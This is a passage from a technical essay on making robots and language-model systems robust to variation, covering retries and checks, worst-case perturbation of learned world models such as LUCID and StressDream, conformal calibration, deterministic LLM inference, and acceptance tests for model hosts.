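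Memory and randomisation seem to work only in combination here. Memoryless policies trained with randomisation shook so badly that the team didn't risk a full test on the robot. The simulator was probably also wrong in an important way, because the team believed Cassie's real centre of mass was far from the simulated one. They varied the simulated centre of mass by up to 25 centimetres, too much for any single gait to suit every value.

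These results support the advice of Xie and colleagues to randomise only the parameters that matter. A developer can find them by changing each parameter in simulation until the policy fails, then comparing that limit with the error that could plausibly occur. Wide randomisation ranges are easier to justify when nobody has measured the real machine, as with Peng and colleagues' arm. Neither approach covers an effect missing from the simulator, such as Minitaur's delay.

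In 2026, Bai and colleagues reported training language-model agents with many harnesses, which applies the same idea to software. The tool interface is varied instead of friction, and the agent can often read about it in the prompt rather than having to infer it. The same test would be useful there, since varying parts of the harness that never change in use could waste training or make the agent worse at its real job.

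### Checking and retrying

A language-model agent uses feedback when it checks its work and tries again. Suppose an agent fails at 20% of its tasks, a perfect check detects every failure, and the agent gets one retry. If the two attempts fail independently, both fail in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of tasks. But if the failures are caused by a condition that both attempts share, such as a backend that rejects every tool call of a certain kind, the retry fails too and the failure rate stays at 20%.

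Most agents probably lie somewhere in between. If *q* is the probability that an attempt at a particular task fails, the failure rate after one retry is the average of *q*² over all tasks:

failure rate after one retry = (average of *q*)² + variance of *q*

If every task has a *q* of 0.2, the variance is zero and the failure rate after one retry is 4%. If a fifth of the tasks always fail and the rest never do, the variance is 0.16 and the rate stays at 20%. If a tenth of the tasks always fail and the rest fail independently on 11.1% of attempts, one retry lowers the overall failure rate from 20% to 11.1%. More retries would not bring it below 10%.

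The consistency scores that Rabanser and colleagues published give a rough idea of the variance. Their median agent scored 0.70, or about 0.63 after correcting for the small sample of five runs per task. For an agent with that consistency and a 20% failure rate, a perfect check and one retry would reduce the failure rate to about 11%, compared with 4% if failures were independent. This estimate is based on repeated runs under the same test conditions, and retrying could help much less if the agent's backend were faulty.

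A retry is therefore more useful if it changes something that may have caused the failure. When vLLM left the marker out of Kimi K2's prompts, resending a request to the same server would have used the same faulty template. Switching hosts, rewording the request or using a different tool makes the second attempt less likely to fail for the same reason.

Real checks also make mistakes. Suppose each attempt independently has a 20% chance of failing, and the agent retries once if the check rejects its work. If the check catches 70% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes, it misses failures on 6% of all tasks (0.2 × 0.3). It rejects the work on another 22%, and a fifth of those retries fail, adding 4.4%. The total failure rate is 10.4%, compared with 4% for a perfect check. Under these assumptions, a retry reduces failures as long as the check rejects bad work more often than good work.

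That condition is easy to meet if the check runs a program's tests or looks up a record in a database. It is harder to meet if a model judges its own answer, because whatever caused it to misread the task may also cause it to approve the result. The check would then be least reliable when the answer is wrong.

Too much correction can also do harm here. Suppose an agent revises every answer, turning 30% of wrong answers right and 10% of right answers wrong. If 20% of its answers are wrong at first, one revision raises that to 22%, and further revisions push it towards 25%. Lotfi and colleagues saw something similar in their small reasoning model with 3-bit weights, which often abandoned correct solutions.

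Delays also cause errors. If a payment goes through but the confirmation arrives after the agent has stopped waiting, a retry duplicates the payment. The agent should check whether the payment exists before retrying, or use a tool that recognises and ignores repeated requests.

The mathematical guarantees of control theory don't usefully carry over to language-model agents. The small-gain theorem requires an upper limit on how much each part of the loop can amplify a disturbance. Nobody has such a limit for a language model, where a tiny rounding error can change one word and then the rest of the answer. Developers can still measure, for each backend and tool, how often a second attempt succeeds after the first fails, and set the number of retries accordingly.

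## Perturbing learned models that have no explicit parameters

The robots in the previous section learned in simulators that had a number for friction, so a designer could raise it by 10% and see what happened. Many robots now learn with a *world model* instead, a neural network that predicts how the robot's surroundings will change after an action. The network learns from recorded images and actions, without anyone specifying the physics. Its millions of weights together determine how far it predicts an egg will slide off a spatula, but no single weight represents the egg's friction, so the designer can't raise the friction by 10% by changing one number.

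### Why arbitrary changes fail

A typical world model has three parts. An encoder compresses camera images into a *latent state*, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. A decoder turns latent states back into images. Training makes the predictions match the recordings, but it doesn't require any single number to represent a physical quantity.

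A model can be useful even when its physics is wrong. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) considered a cart that has to balance a pole. They chose random, incorrect equations for the pole's motion and calculated the feedback that would stabilise them. For a wide variety of these equations, the feedback also stabilised the true system, even though the equations did not give the pole's length or the cart's mass accurately.

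Suppose a world model for a toy car stores the heading as two numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle. All real headings lie on a circle of radius 1. The car faces east, at (1, 0), and can turn by at most 3.6 degrees per step. Changing the state to (1.1, 0) gives a point off the circle, which isn't a real heading. The decoder may draw the same car as before or one that couldn't exist. Changing the state to (0, 1) gives a real heading, north, but the car can't turn 90 degrees in one step. To represent a turn the car could make in one step, a perturbation has to move the state along the circle by at most 3.6 degrees.

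In a real latent state, nobody knows where the circle is. If one direction out of 544 controlled the heading, a random change would typically have only about 4% of its length in that direction. Random changes to the weights have a similar problem, because a 10% rise in friction would correspond to a coordinated change in many of them.

Impossible outcomes in the uncertainty set do more harm under worst-case optimisation because it searches for the worst outcome, whether or not that outcome could happen. Suppose the worst realistic outcome scores 80 for a careful action and 30 for a careless one. If the uncertainty set also lets the egg jump off the plate by itself, the worst outcome scores zero for both. The worst-case scores no longer distinguish the two actions, and the robot may do nothing useful.

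### Disagreement within an ensemble

An *ensemble* is several models trained on the same task, usually from different random seeds. A designer can train a controller to work with all of them. Pignat, Girgin and Calinon did this for a robot arm in *Generative adversarial training of product of policies* (2020). They warn that a controller trained on a single model can behave disastrously if, for example, the model overestimates the arm's inertia.

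Disagreement within the ensemble can also warn that the robot has reached a situation with little training data. This matters for *safety filters*, programs that check each action a robot is about to take and replace dangerous ones. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes such a filter, built on a latent world model and used to stop a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. But *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports that filters of this kind can confidently classify a dangerous situation as safe when it is unlike the training data. The filter in that paper, UNISafe, therefore treats high uncertainty as a hazard in itself. According to its project page, *UNISafe* (Seo and Nakamura, 2025), the robot halts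 only if the images differ enough from the training data to make the predictions unreliable, so blocks in a new colour don't necessarily stop it.

Disagreement between the models in an ensemble mainly measures a lack of data, not variation in the world. Suppose half the spatulas in the training data were oily and the cameras couldn't see the oil. With enough data, all five models would learn that the egg slides far about half the time. They would agree closely, although nobody could predict whether the next egg would slide far. Five models trained only on dry spatulas could also agree and all be wrong about oily ones.

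### Adding a disturbance

In a physics simulator, the designer can apply a random force, as Tan and colleagues did to their simulated robot. A sideways push can stand in for wind, a slope or a badly measured mass, so the force doesn't have to reproduce the real cause of an error.

This requires somewhere for the force to enter. A learned model has a force input only if someone measured forces while recording the training data. Otherwise, the designer has to add the disturbance *d* to the predicted latent state:

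*z*′ = *f*(*z*, *a*) + *d*

Here *z* is the current latent state, *a* the action and *z*′ the next latent state. The designer must decide how large the disturbance *d* can be. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) sets limits from data. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method explained below, to bound the errors in a model's latent predictions, and gives the bounds to a robust controller. This settles how large *d* can be, but a disturbance of a given size can be harmless in one direction and physically impossible in another.

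### Recovering the physical parameters

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PIN-WM*, avoid the problem by building a world model that does have physical parameters. Their method, for robots that push and flip objects, has five steps:

1. Move a camera around the object and build a model of its appearance.
2. Have the robot push the object at random a few times and record the images.
3. Repeat the same pushes in a physics simulator and render what the camera would see.
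4. Adjust the simulated mass, inertia, friction and restitution (bounciness) until the rendered images match the recorded ones.
5. Make many copies of the simulator, vary these parameters and the object's appearance around the recovered values, and train the robot's policy on all the copies.

The last step is domain randomisation around measured values. The simulator is differentiable, so the program can calculate how each parameter affects the images. On a real robot, the trained policies succeeded in 75% of pushing tasks and 65% of flipping tasks without further training.

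The method assumes that objects are rigid and have known shapes. A fried egg bends, so it would need a different simulator with more parameters. Where the assumptions hold, the method is probably the best option, because an engineer can understand and check a tolerance such as "friction within 10%". The designer can also test friction values that never occurred in the recordings.

### Worst-case changes to predicted transitions

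*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) proposes LUCID, a method for systems whose physics is too hard to write down, such as a robot sliding a fried egg onto a plate. Many world models predict a distribution of next states rather than a single one, and LUCID searches that distribution for bad outcomes. If the training data contain both oily and dry spatulas that look alike, the distribution should cover both outcomes.

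The first test used a simulated car that travels at 1 metre per second and can turn at up to 1.25 radians per second. At random moments its steering flips, so that a right turn becomes a left turn. The car has to stay out of a circle with a 25-centimetre radius. The world model receives only images and actions, so it can't observe the flips directly. The best worst-case action is to drive straight, because a flip then has no effect.

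Under the first of the two conditions on LUCID's uncertainty set, the disturbance can replace the model's distribution of next states only with a distribution *Q* inside a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius ε around the original.

Suppose that, in a simplified version of the car example, the model gives a probability of 80% to normal steering, just under 20% to flipped steering, and one in a million to a sudden sideways jump. Making an outcome with probability *p* certain requires a divergence of ln(1/*p*), which is 0.22 for normal steering, 1.61 for a flip and 13.8 for the jump. With a radius ε of 2, the disturbance can therefore flip the steering at every step but can't make the jump certain.

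Many latent models predict a normal distribution instead of a list of outcomes. Shifting its mean by *m* without changing its standard deviation σ gives a divergence of *m*²/(2σ²), so a radius of 2 allows a shift of up to two standard deviations. The disturbance can therefore move the state farther where the model's predictions are more spread out.

The second condition excludes unfamiliar states. A neural network may give a fairly high probability to latent states that correspond to nothing real, and a worst-case search will find them. Seo and Bajcsy train another network on the latent states from the recordings to score how unfamiliar a state is. A disturbance is allowed only if the probability that this score exceeds a set limit stays below a small value, such as 1%.

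In the example of the toy car's heading, the ball should exclude the sudden turn to north, and the unfamiliarity limit should exclude the point off the circle.

### Setting the limits by conformal calibration

The two limits determine how cautious the robot is. *Conformal prediction* sets them from measured errors, without assuming the errors follow a normal distribution or any other particular one.

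Suppose a developer has nine recorded runs that the model didn't train on, and scores each one by how wrong the model was. A tenth run comes from the same source. If the order of the ten runs carries no information, the tenth score is equally likely to take any rank, so it has at most a 10% chance of being the highest. If the developer sets the limit at the highest of the nine known scores, the new score has at least a 90% chance of staying within it.

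In general, with *n* calibration runs and an acceptable miss rate of α, the limit is the *k*th smallest score, where:

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For the car, Seo and Bajcsy used 1,000 calibration runs and a miss rate of 1%. Each limit is the 991st smallest score, because (1,000 + 1) × 0.99 = 990.99, which rounds up to 991.

The score for the ball is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the latent distribution the encoder computes from the actual images and the distribution the model predicted. In the simplified car, this divergence is 0.22 after a normal step and 1.61 after a flip. Consecutive steps of a run depend on each other and can't count as separate samples, so LUCID scores each run by its worst step. Nearly every 100-step run includes a flip and scores 1.61. The calibrated radius is then 1.61, just large enough to allow a flip at every step.

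Using the worst step also makes the 99% guarantee cover every step of a new run at once. The same procedure sets the limit for unfamiliar states, so both limits hold together in at least 98% of runs.

The unfamiliarity limit rarely rejects a familiar state, but the calibration doesn't show how many impossible states it lets through, because the developer has no sample of impossible states. The guarantee is also an average over runs like the calibration runs, so it may not hold for a particular kind of run. Seo and Bajcsy note that it may also weaken as the disturbance pushes the predictions away from the calibration data.

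### The game between action and disturbance

A single bad step rarely causes an accident, so the disturbance has to plan ahead, and so does the controller. Let ℓ(*z*) be a safety score that is negative when the robot has failed. The value of a state is the lowest safety score the robot can guarantee from then on:

*V*(*z*) = min { ℓ(*z*), max over *a* of min over *Q* of E_*Q*[*V*(*z*′)] }

This resembles the robust Bellman equation in the previous section, but it tracks the worst moment instead of adding up rewards. LUCID finds an approximate solution by training three networks inside the world model:

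1. The controller chooses an action, and the world model predicts the next state.
2. The disturbance network shifts the mean and the spread of that prediction.
3. A critic network learns to estimate the lowest future safety score.
4. Training changes the disturbance network to lower this estimate, with a penalty for exceeding either limit.
5. Training changes the controller to raise the estimate.

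In the car experiment, the disturbance network received twice as many updates as the controller, so that the controller would train against a strong disturbance.

The safety filter lets the robot's normal policy act if the critic's estimate for its action is positive. Otherwise, the trained controller takes over. Seo and Bajcsy prove that the calculated value never exceeds the true one if the uncertainty set contains the true transitions and the program solves the game exactly. In practice, the penalties can let the disturbance slightly exceed its limits, and the training may not find the worst disturbance or the best response.

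### How well the method works on the car

The car's true physics is known, so the researchers could calculate which states are unsafe under the worst disturbance. They also tested a car without flips that drifts by up to 0.3 metres per second along each axis. The table shows false alarms (the percentage of safe states that a filter classified as unsafe) and misses (the percentage of unsafe states that it classified as safe).

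| Filter | False alarms, flips | Misses, flips | False alarms, drift | Misses, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.6 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| Worst of ten random predictions | 5.7 | 2.6 | 16.2 | 1.7 |
| LUCID | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| LUCID with half the radius | 1.1 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 27.1 |
| LUCID with twice the radius | 12.6 | 2.2 | 73.3 | 0.7 |
| LUCID without the unfamiliarity limit | 38.1 | 0.1 | 75.9 | 0.0 |
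| LUCID with ordinary distance | 79.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 25.0 |

The last row replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence with ordinary distance in the latent space. Although the researchers calibrated that limit too, the filter classified most safe states as unsafe in one test and missed a quarter of the unsafe states in the other. This is good evidence that calibrating the size of a disturbance isn't enough if the measure of size is only weakly related to the physics.

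The radius also has to be fairly accurate. With drift, doubling the radius raised false alarms from 2.3% to 73.3%, even with the unfamiliarity limit still in place.

With flipped steering, taking the worst of ten random predictions worked about as well as LUCID at classifying states. This is expected because if a flip has a probability of 20%, ten predictions include at least one flip 89% of the time. LUCID had a clearer advantage under drift, where many small deviations are possible and random predictions are less likely to include the harmful ones. LUCID also did better when the filters steered the car. With flips, the car failed in 3.8% of 1,000 runs with LUCID, 6.1% with the worst of ten predictions, and 11.4% with the average prediction.

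Another test reversed the game by choosing disturbances to help the car. The most helpful plausible disturbance never flips the steering, so LUCID's classifications of states should match those for a car without flips. They nearly did, with 0.9% false alarms and 5.9% misses, although LUCID's world model had trained only on cars with flips. Without the unfamiliarity limit, misses rose to 31.8% because the disturbance could help the car escape in impossible ways.

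### Results on robot arms

The next test used a simulated robot arm that tilts one block so that a second slides onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied, and the robot never received their values. Each policy ran 2,000 times.

| Filter | Success, first policy | Failure, first policy | Success, second policy | Failure, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | 55% | 42% |
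| Average prediction | 45% | 54% | 56% | 40% |
| LUCID without the unfamiliarity limit | 0% | 43% | 0% | 11% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% | 63% | 24% |

The first policy learned by trial and error, and the second by imitating successful runs. Without the unfamiliarity limit, neither policy ever completed the task, because the disturbance could make the block fall in ways that real blocks don't. The extra caution didn't make the first policy safe, since it still failed 43% of the time.

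The researchers then replayed 100 successful human-controlled runs under 20 combinations of physical values. With LUCID, 77 of the 100 avoided failure under every combination, compared with 10 without a filter. But LUCID hardly changed the share of replays that completed the task (34%, compared with 33% without a filter). Most of the prevented failures apparently became runs that neither succeeded nor failed. This is partly a limit of the test, since a recorded sequence of actions can't adapt after the filter has moved the arm.

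LUCID still helped when the physical values were fixed. With the first policy, it succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 60% for the filter that used average predictions. Some uncertainty remained because the cameras couldn't show the blocks' exact positions and angles, and the world model was imperfect. LUCID therefore also protects against some errors that don't come from changing conditions.

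A real Franka robot arm had to serve a fried egg without dropping it or turning it over. The researchers changed the friction by leaving the spatula bare or covering it with one of two kinds of tape. They recorded 900 human-controlled runs to train the world model and used 50 others for calibration. Fifty runs can support a coverage guarantee of at most 50/51, or about 98%, for each limit. About one in ten batches of 50 calibration runs would give a limit that covers less than 95.5% of new runs.

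They tested the safety filter by replaying 50 recorded runs on all three surfaces, or 150 trials per filter. The failure rate fell from 44% to 13%. The 44% is probably the rate for the filter that used average predictions, since 30 of the 50 recordings had originally ended in failure and replaying them without a filter should give a rate closer to 60%.

In a separate test, LUCID chose between actions instead of overriding them. A robot policy called π₀.₅ proposed eight short action sequences, and the robot carried out the one with the best predicted outcome under the worst-case disturbance. Success rose from 35% to 70% (7 to 14 of 20 trials). Choosing by ordinary predictions gave no improvement over the policy alone. Two equally good methods would differ by seven successes about 6% of the time, so the result is promising but needs more trials. The 150 replays are stronger evidence, though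 they reuse the same 50 recordings and cover only one task.

### Worst-case changes to a language model's activations

Language models have latent states too, in the activations that pass between their layers. *Latent adversarial training* applies worst-case changes to these:

1. Run a training example through the model up to a chosen layer.
2. Search for the change to the activations, within a size limit, that raises the loss most.
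3. Pass the changed activations through the remaining layers.
4. Update the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite the change.

Sharpness-aware minimisation works similarly but changes the weights. A developer who changes activations doesn't have to list every possible cause of variation, because a new wording, a rounding error and a different backend all affect the answer by changing the activations somewhere.

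The size limit has the same problem as ordinary distance in LUCID's tests. In a layer with 4,000 activations, a change of length 4 could move one activation by 4 or all of them by about 0.06. Real requests may never produce the first change, in which case training the model to withstand it could reduce ordinary performance for no benefit. The rescaling objection to weight noise also applies, because the scale of a layer's activations is just as arbitrary.

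Researchers have used latent adversarial training mainly to make models harder to misuse. Its success at that doesn't show that it helps with natural variation, which may move the activations in different directions. A developer could calibrate the limit for natural variation by running the same prompts on several backends and recording how far and in which directions the activations move. This would be harder for rewordings, because two versions of a request often have different numbers of tokens, so their activations don't line up.

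### Video world models for testing policies

LUCID needs a model that gives an explicit distribution over next latent states. Many newer world models instead generate video, starting from random noise and removing it step by step until a plausible video of the robot's next few moments remains. Developers use these videos to test policies because real trials are slow and sometimes dangerous.

If a spill occurs in 5% of the videos a model generates for an action, ten random videos will contain no spill about 60% of the time. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for starting noise that leads to an accident. With the action and the earlier images fixed, the starting noise completely determines the video, so it can serve as the disturbance.

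The user describes the accident in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". A vision-language model estimates the probability that the description fits the video. The program then adjusts the noise to raise that probability.

Unrestricted changes to the noise produce impossible videos, just as unrestricted changes to a latent state do. The driving model in the study starts from 921,600 random numbers. The length of such noise is nearly always close to 960, the square root of 921,600, so the program penalises noise that is much longer or shorter. It also penalises regular patterns in the noise and correlations between the numbers.

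One test of a robot model used 100 recorded runs that had ended in failure. The generated videos showed 54% of these failures with random noise and 94% with the method. This test can't reveal false alarms, since a method that predicted failure every time would score 100%. Other examples are more reassuring about false alarms. The method produced a spill from an open bag of coffee beans, but not from a closed bag of beans or an open bag of sticky sweets. In a test on the car with flipped steering, it also continued to recognise safe actions correctly at a high rate.

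The team then used the videos to improve a policy. They had 40 successful demonstrations of each task, and gave a weight of 0.1 to those whose actions could lead to failure in the videos. The policy's success rate on the real robot rose from 39% to 71%, with 20 trials per task. The method is slow because current models take several minutes to generate each video. The vision-language model's score can also rise without any meaningful change in the video.

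### Variation that is missing from the training data

Neither LUCID nor the search over noise can find an outcome that the world model never learned. Suppose all the training spatulas were dry, and the model predicts that an egg will slide 10 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 1. On an oily spatula, the egg would slide 18. Shifting the prediction that far requires a divergence of 8²/2, or 32. If the largest errors in the calibration runs were about three standard deviations, the calibrated radius would be only 4.5, which allows a shift of 3 centimetres. Extra calibration runs on dry spatulas wouldn't help. The unfamiliarity limit could even reject the oily outcome, because nothing like it appears in the recordings.

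Seo, Veer and colleagues showed this limit with two versions of a driving model. The search produced collisions in the version trained on collision videos, but not in the version trained without them. The videos it produced with the second version matched the description of a collision less well than random videos from the first. A developer who tested a driving policy only in the second version might conclude that the policy never crashes.

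A robot can still detect some missing conditions while running. If the egg slides much further than predicted, the prediction error will exceed the calibrated limit, and the robot can stop. An ensemble may give an earlier warning if the cameras can see the new condition. If they can't see the oil, the robot gets no warning until the egg moves, which may be too late.

The main remedy is therefore to record more varied data, and someone has to decide which conditions to vary. Seo and Bajcsy call for data that include failures, rare outcomes and different physical conditions. For rigid objects, PIN-WM offers an easier option, because a designer can raise the friction value it recovers above any in the recordings.

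A developer can estimate how badly a method copes with a condition missing from its training and calibration data by deliberately leaving one out. With the egg, the developer would train and calibrate on two spatula surfaces, test on the third, then repeat the process with each of the other surfaces left out.

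## Reducing variation at its source

A retry helps only after something has gone wrong, and a well-chosen setting has no benefit unless it interacts with the noise factor. If neither makes a system steady enough, the designer can pay to reduce variation in the noise factor, an approach called *tolerance design*. For example, a factory might buy resistors accurate to within 1% instead of 5%.

The benefit of spending money to reduce a noise factor depends on how much of the variation that factor causes. The variances contributed by independent factors add up. If three factors contribute 9, 4 and 1 to the variance of a score, the standard deviation is 3.7 points. Halving the spread of the first factor cuts its contribution to 2.25 and the standard deviation to 2.7, while removing the third factor completely only lowers the standard deviation to 3.6. A designer should therefore measure the contributions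 before paying to reduce any of them.

### How a busy server changes an answer

Developers have worked hard to remove the variation that server load causes in language-model serving. This variation comes from rounding, which can make a total depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave an example in which adding the same eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different totals.

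A language model can give different outputs for the same request because the server's batch size varies. For a given batch, the routines that generate text add numbers in a fixed order, but that order changes with the batch size, which can change how the sums are rounded. In a large batch, each GPU core can calculate one request's sum from start to finish. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the routine splits each sum between several cores and then adds the partial results. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can't see or control. A common explanation for the varying outputs was that a GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time.

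To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". From that point the model was continuing two different texts, and later near-ties between candidate tokens split the 992 further.

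### Fixing the order of addition

A *batch-invariant* routine adds up a request's numbers in the same order whatever else the server is processing. Attention is the hardest operation to make batch-invariant. To generate one token, the model has to sum over the whole conversation so far, and splitting that sum between cores saves a lot of time. Serving software usually chooses however many pieces will keep the GPU busy, so it might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 one time and two of 500 the next. Thinking Machines Lab's method keeps the size of the pieces constant instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

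Batch-invariant routines made all 1,000 answers about Feynman identical. The company measured the slowdown in a separate test, with the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with vLLM's defaults, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a better attention routine, which was still 62% longer than the default.

SGLang's developers built on this work within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% in deterministic mode, though the workloads were different, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. In tests of 50 trials each, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while deterministic mode produced only one in every test. Deterministic mode also makes random sampling repeatable by generating the random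 numbers from a seed supplied with the request. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility because of the slowdown.

### Deterministic serving in 2026

The slowdown can be much greater for larger models under live traffic. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, ran Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four GPUs. Depending on the load, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its normal mode, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. Some of the largest ratios come from overloaded runs in which the queue kept growing, so they exaggerate the slowdown at manageable loads.

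The modes also don't always produce identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared, bit by bit, the raw scores a model gives every possible next token. vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in every test on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Gemma 3 4B both engines' modes showed mismatches in every kind of test, including changes in batch size and reuse of earlier calculations. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* labels the feature beta and lists the models its developers have tested, which include Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. A mismatch in the last bit often leaves the text unchanged, and Qin and colleagues don't necessarily consider it a bug, but an operator who needs exact repeatability should test the particular model.

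Researchers have tried several ways to lower the cost:

- *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing determinism could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. Its system generates tokens with the ordinary fast routines, recalculates them in a fixed order for the requests that need it, and goes back if they disagree.
- *CoRun* (2026) relies on the fact that most fast routines give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of the same shape. It therefore controls the shape, using padding, instead of replacing the routines.
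- Xin and colleagues observe that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that the batch affects the result through the engine's choice between them. Their system fixes the few values that determine this choice. Its typical time per token was about 10% above normal.

The last method has its own robust-design problem, because its values are tuned for particular traffic and can be slow on other traffic. In one test, processing long documents took 4.17 times as long with values tuned for short chats as with values tuned for long documents. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant routines written for training and serving one family of models, and calls the overhead in generating text negligible. Writing such routines may be realistic for a large developer, but few hosts could do it for every model they serve.

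Exact repeatability is also limited to a single deployment. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) got identical results by fixing the GPU model, the software versions, the quantisation format and the number of GPUs sharing the calculation. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control any of these when others host the model.

### Repeatable answers can be wrong

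Removing the effect of server load hardly changes a model's accuracy. Xin and colleagues ran the 1,319 GSM8K maths problems through SGLang's normal mode at three loads. For the Qwen model, the text of the answer changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, compared with 93.6% in the deterministic mode. Server load is like the third factor in the opening example, at least for average accuracy on this benchmark.

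Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always outputs zeros would be deterministic. Similarly, a batch-invariant vLLM would have left the marker out of Kimi K2's prompts every time. Determinism can even make an error harder to recover from, because retrying a request at temperature zero returns the same wrong answer.

Identical arithmetic from run to run lets an engineer reproduce a bad answer exactly and look for its cause. It may also make reinforcement learning more stable. In that kind of training, one program writes the answers and another recalculates their probabilities, and rounding can make the two disagree. In one of Xin and colleagues' training runs with the normal software, the reward collapsed from 0.733 to 0.436. It reached 0.843 when both programs used identical arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse and prevented it in two ways, by making the programs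 agree exactly and by applying a standard statistical correction for the disagreement.

### Acceptance tests for hosts

Someone choosing a host should worry first about faults in templates, parameters and parsers, which can cost far more accuracy than server load. Factories deal with faulty components by testing deliveries before accepting them. Moonshot offers an equivalent for its models, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which it released with Kimi K2.6. It has six checks:

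| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | parameters such as temperature that the host doesn't enforce correctly |
| OCRBench | a broken image pipeline, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | faults that build up in long answers, from the cache or from quantisation |
| Tool calls | calls at the wrong time or in an invalid format |
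| SWE-bench | failures in complete coding tasks |

A host must pass the first check before starting the benchmarks, to avoid spending hours testing a server that ignores the temperature setting. Kimi reports that the full sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each. The coding check isn't public because it depends on a separate sandbox.

The tool-call check compares the host with Moonshot's own service. *Precision* is the share of the host's calls that occur where Moonshot's service also makes one, and *recall* is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host reproduces. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). EvalScope's *k2 verifier* gives 0.73 as a rough pass mark for Kimi K2 Thinking. After the repairs to vLLM, the earlier Kimi K2 had a precision of 82% and a recall of 85%, for an F1 of 0.84, but 318 of its 1,325 calls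 (24%) still failed validation. F1 measures only whether the host calls tools at the right moments, so the format of the calls needs a separate check.

An acceptance test shows that something is wrong but not where. The engineer who debugged Kimi K2 on vLLM found the main fault by building the complete prompt outside vLLM and sending it through a simpler interface that skips vLLM's template step. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in that step. The raw output then showed that the parser was discarding valid calls. For subtler cases, he recommends comparing the exact sequence of token IDs that reaches the model.

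Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models and works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang to fix the causes of variation. Fixing them in the shared software probably takes the least effort, since one correction to vLLM reaches every host that installs the update.

### How many prompts a test needs

A small test can easily pass a bad host. To compare two hosts with true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent prompts needed on each is about:

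*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false positive 5% of the time when the hosts are equal. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, meaning the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. For accuracies of 90% and 87%, the formula gives about 1,800 prompts per host. With 200 prompts each, the test would detect the difference about one time in six. Finding no significant difference in such a small test is therefore weak evidence that the hosts are equally good.

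Running the same prompts on both hosts can reduce the number of prompts needed. The difference in accuracy then depends only on the prompts that one host gets right and the other gets wrong, and McNemar's test compares how many of these each host got right. If the first host alone is right on 4% of prompts and the second alone on 1%, about 430 prompts are enough to detect the three-point gap. Xin and colleagues used this method to compare their system with SGLang's deterministic mode. Each Qwen accuracy was uncertain by about 1.3 points either way, but the difference between the two systems was uncertain by only about 0.6 to 0.8 points.

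The verifier runs each of AIME's 30 questions 32 times, which makes 960 answers. These measure quite precisely how a host handles those 30 questions, but they are much weaker evidence of how it handles other questions than answers to 960 different questions would be.

A system that fails rarely can still pass every trial in a test. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a test with no failures shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 1%. For Moonshot's 1,286 valid tool calls, the limit is about 0.23%, provided the calls are independent and resemble those in use. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a failure.

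### Faults that no test included

Passing an acceptance test is weak evidence of how a system will perform under conditions the test left out, or after the host's next software update. In August 2025, three faults got past Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks, and initial releases to small "canary" groups. Two were the routing error and the compiler fault. The third, a misconfiguration on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an English question could get an answer with Thai characters in the middle.

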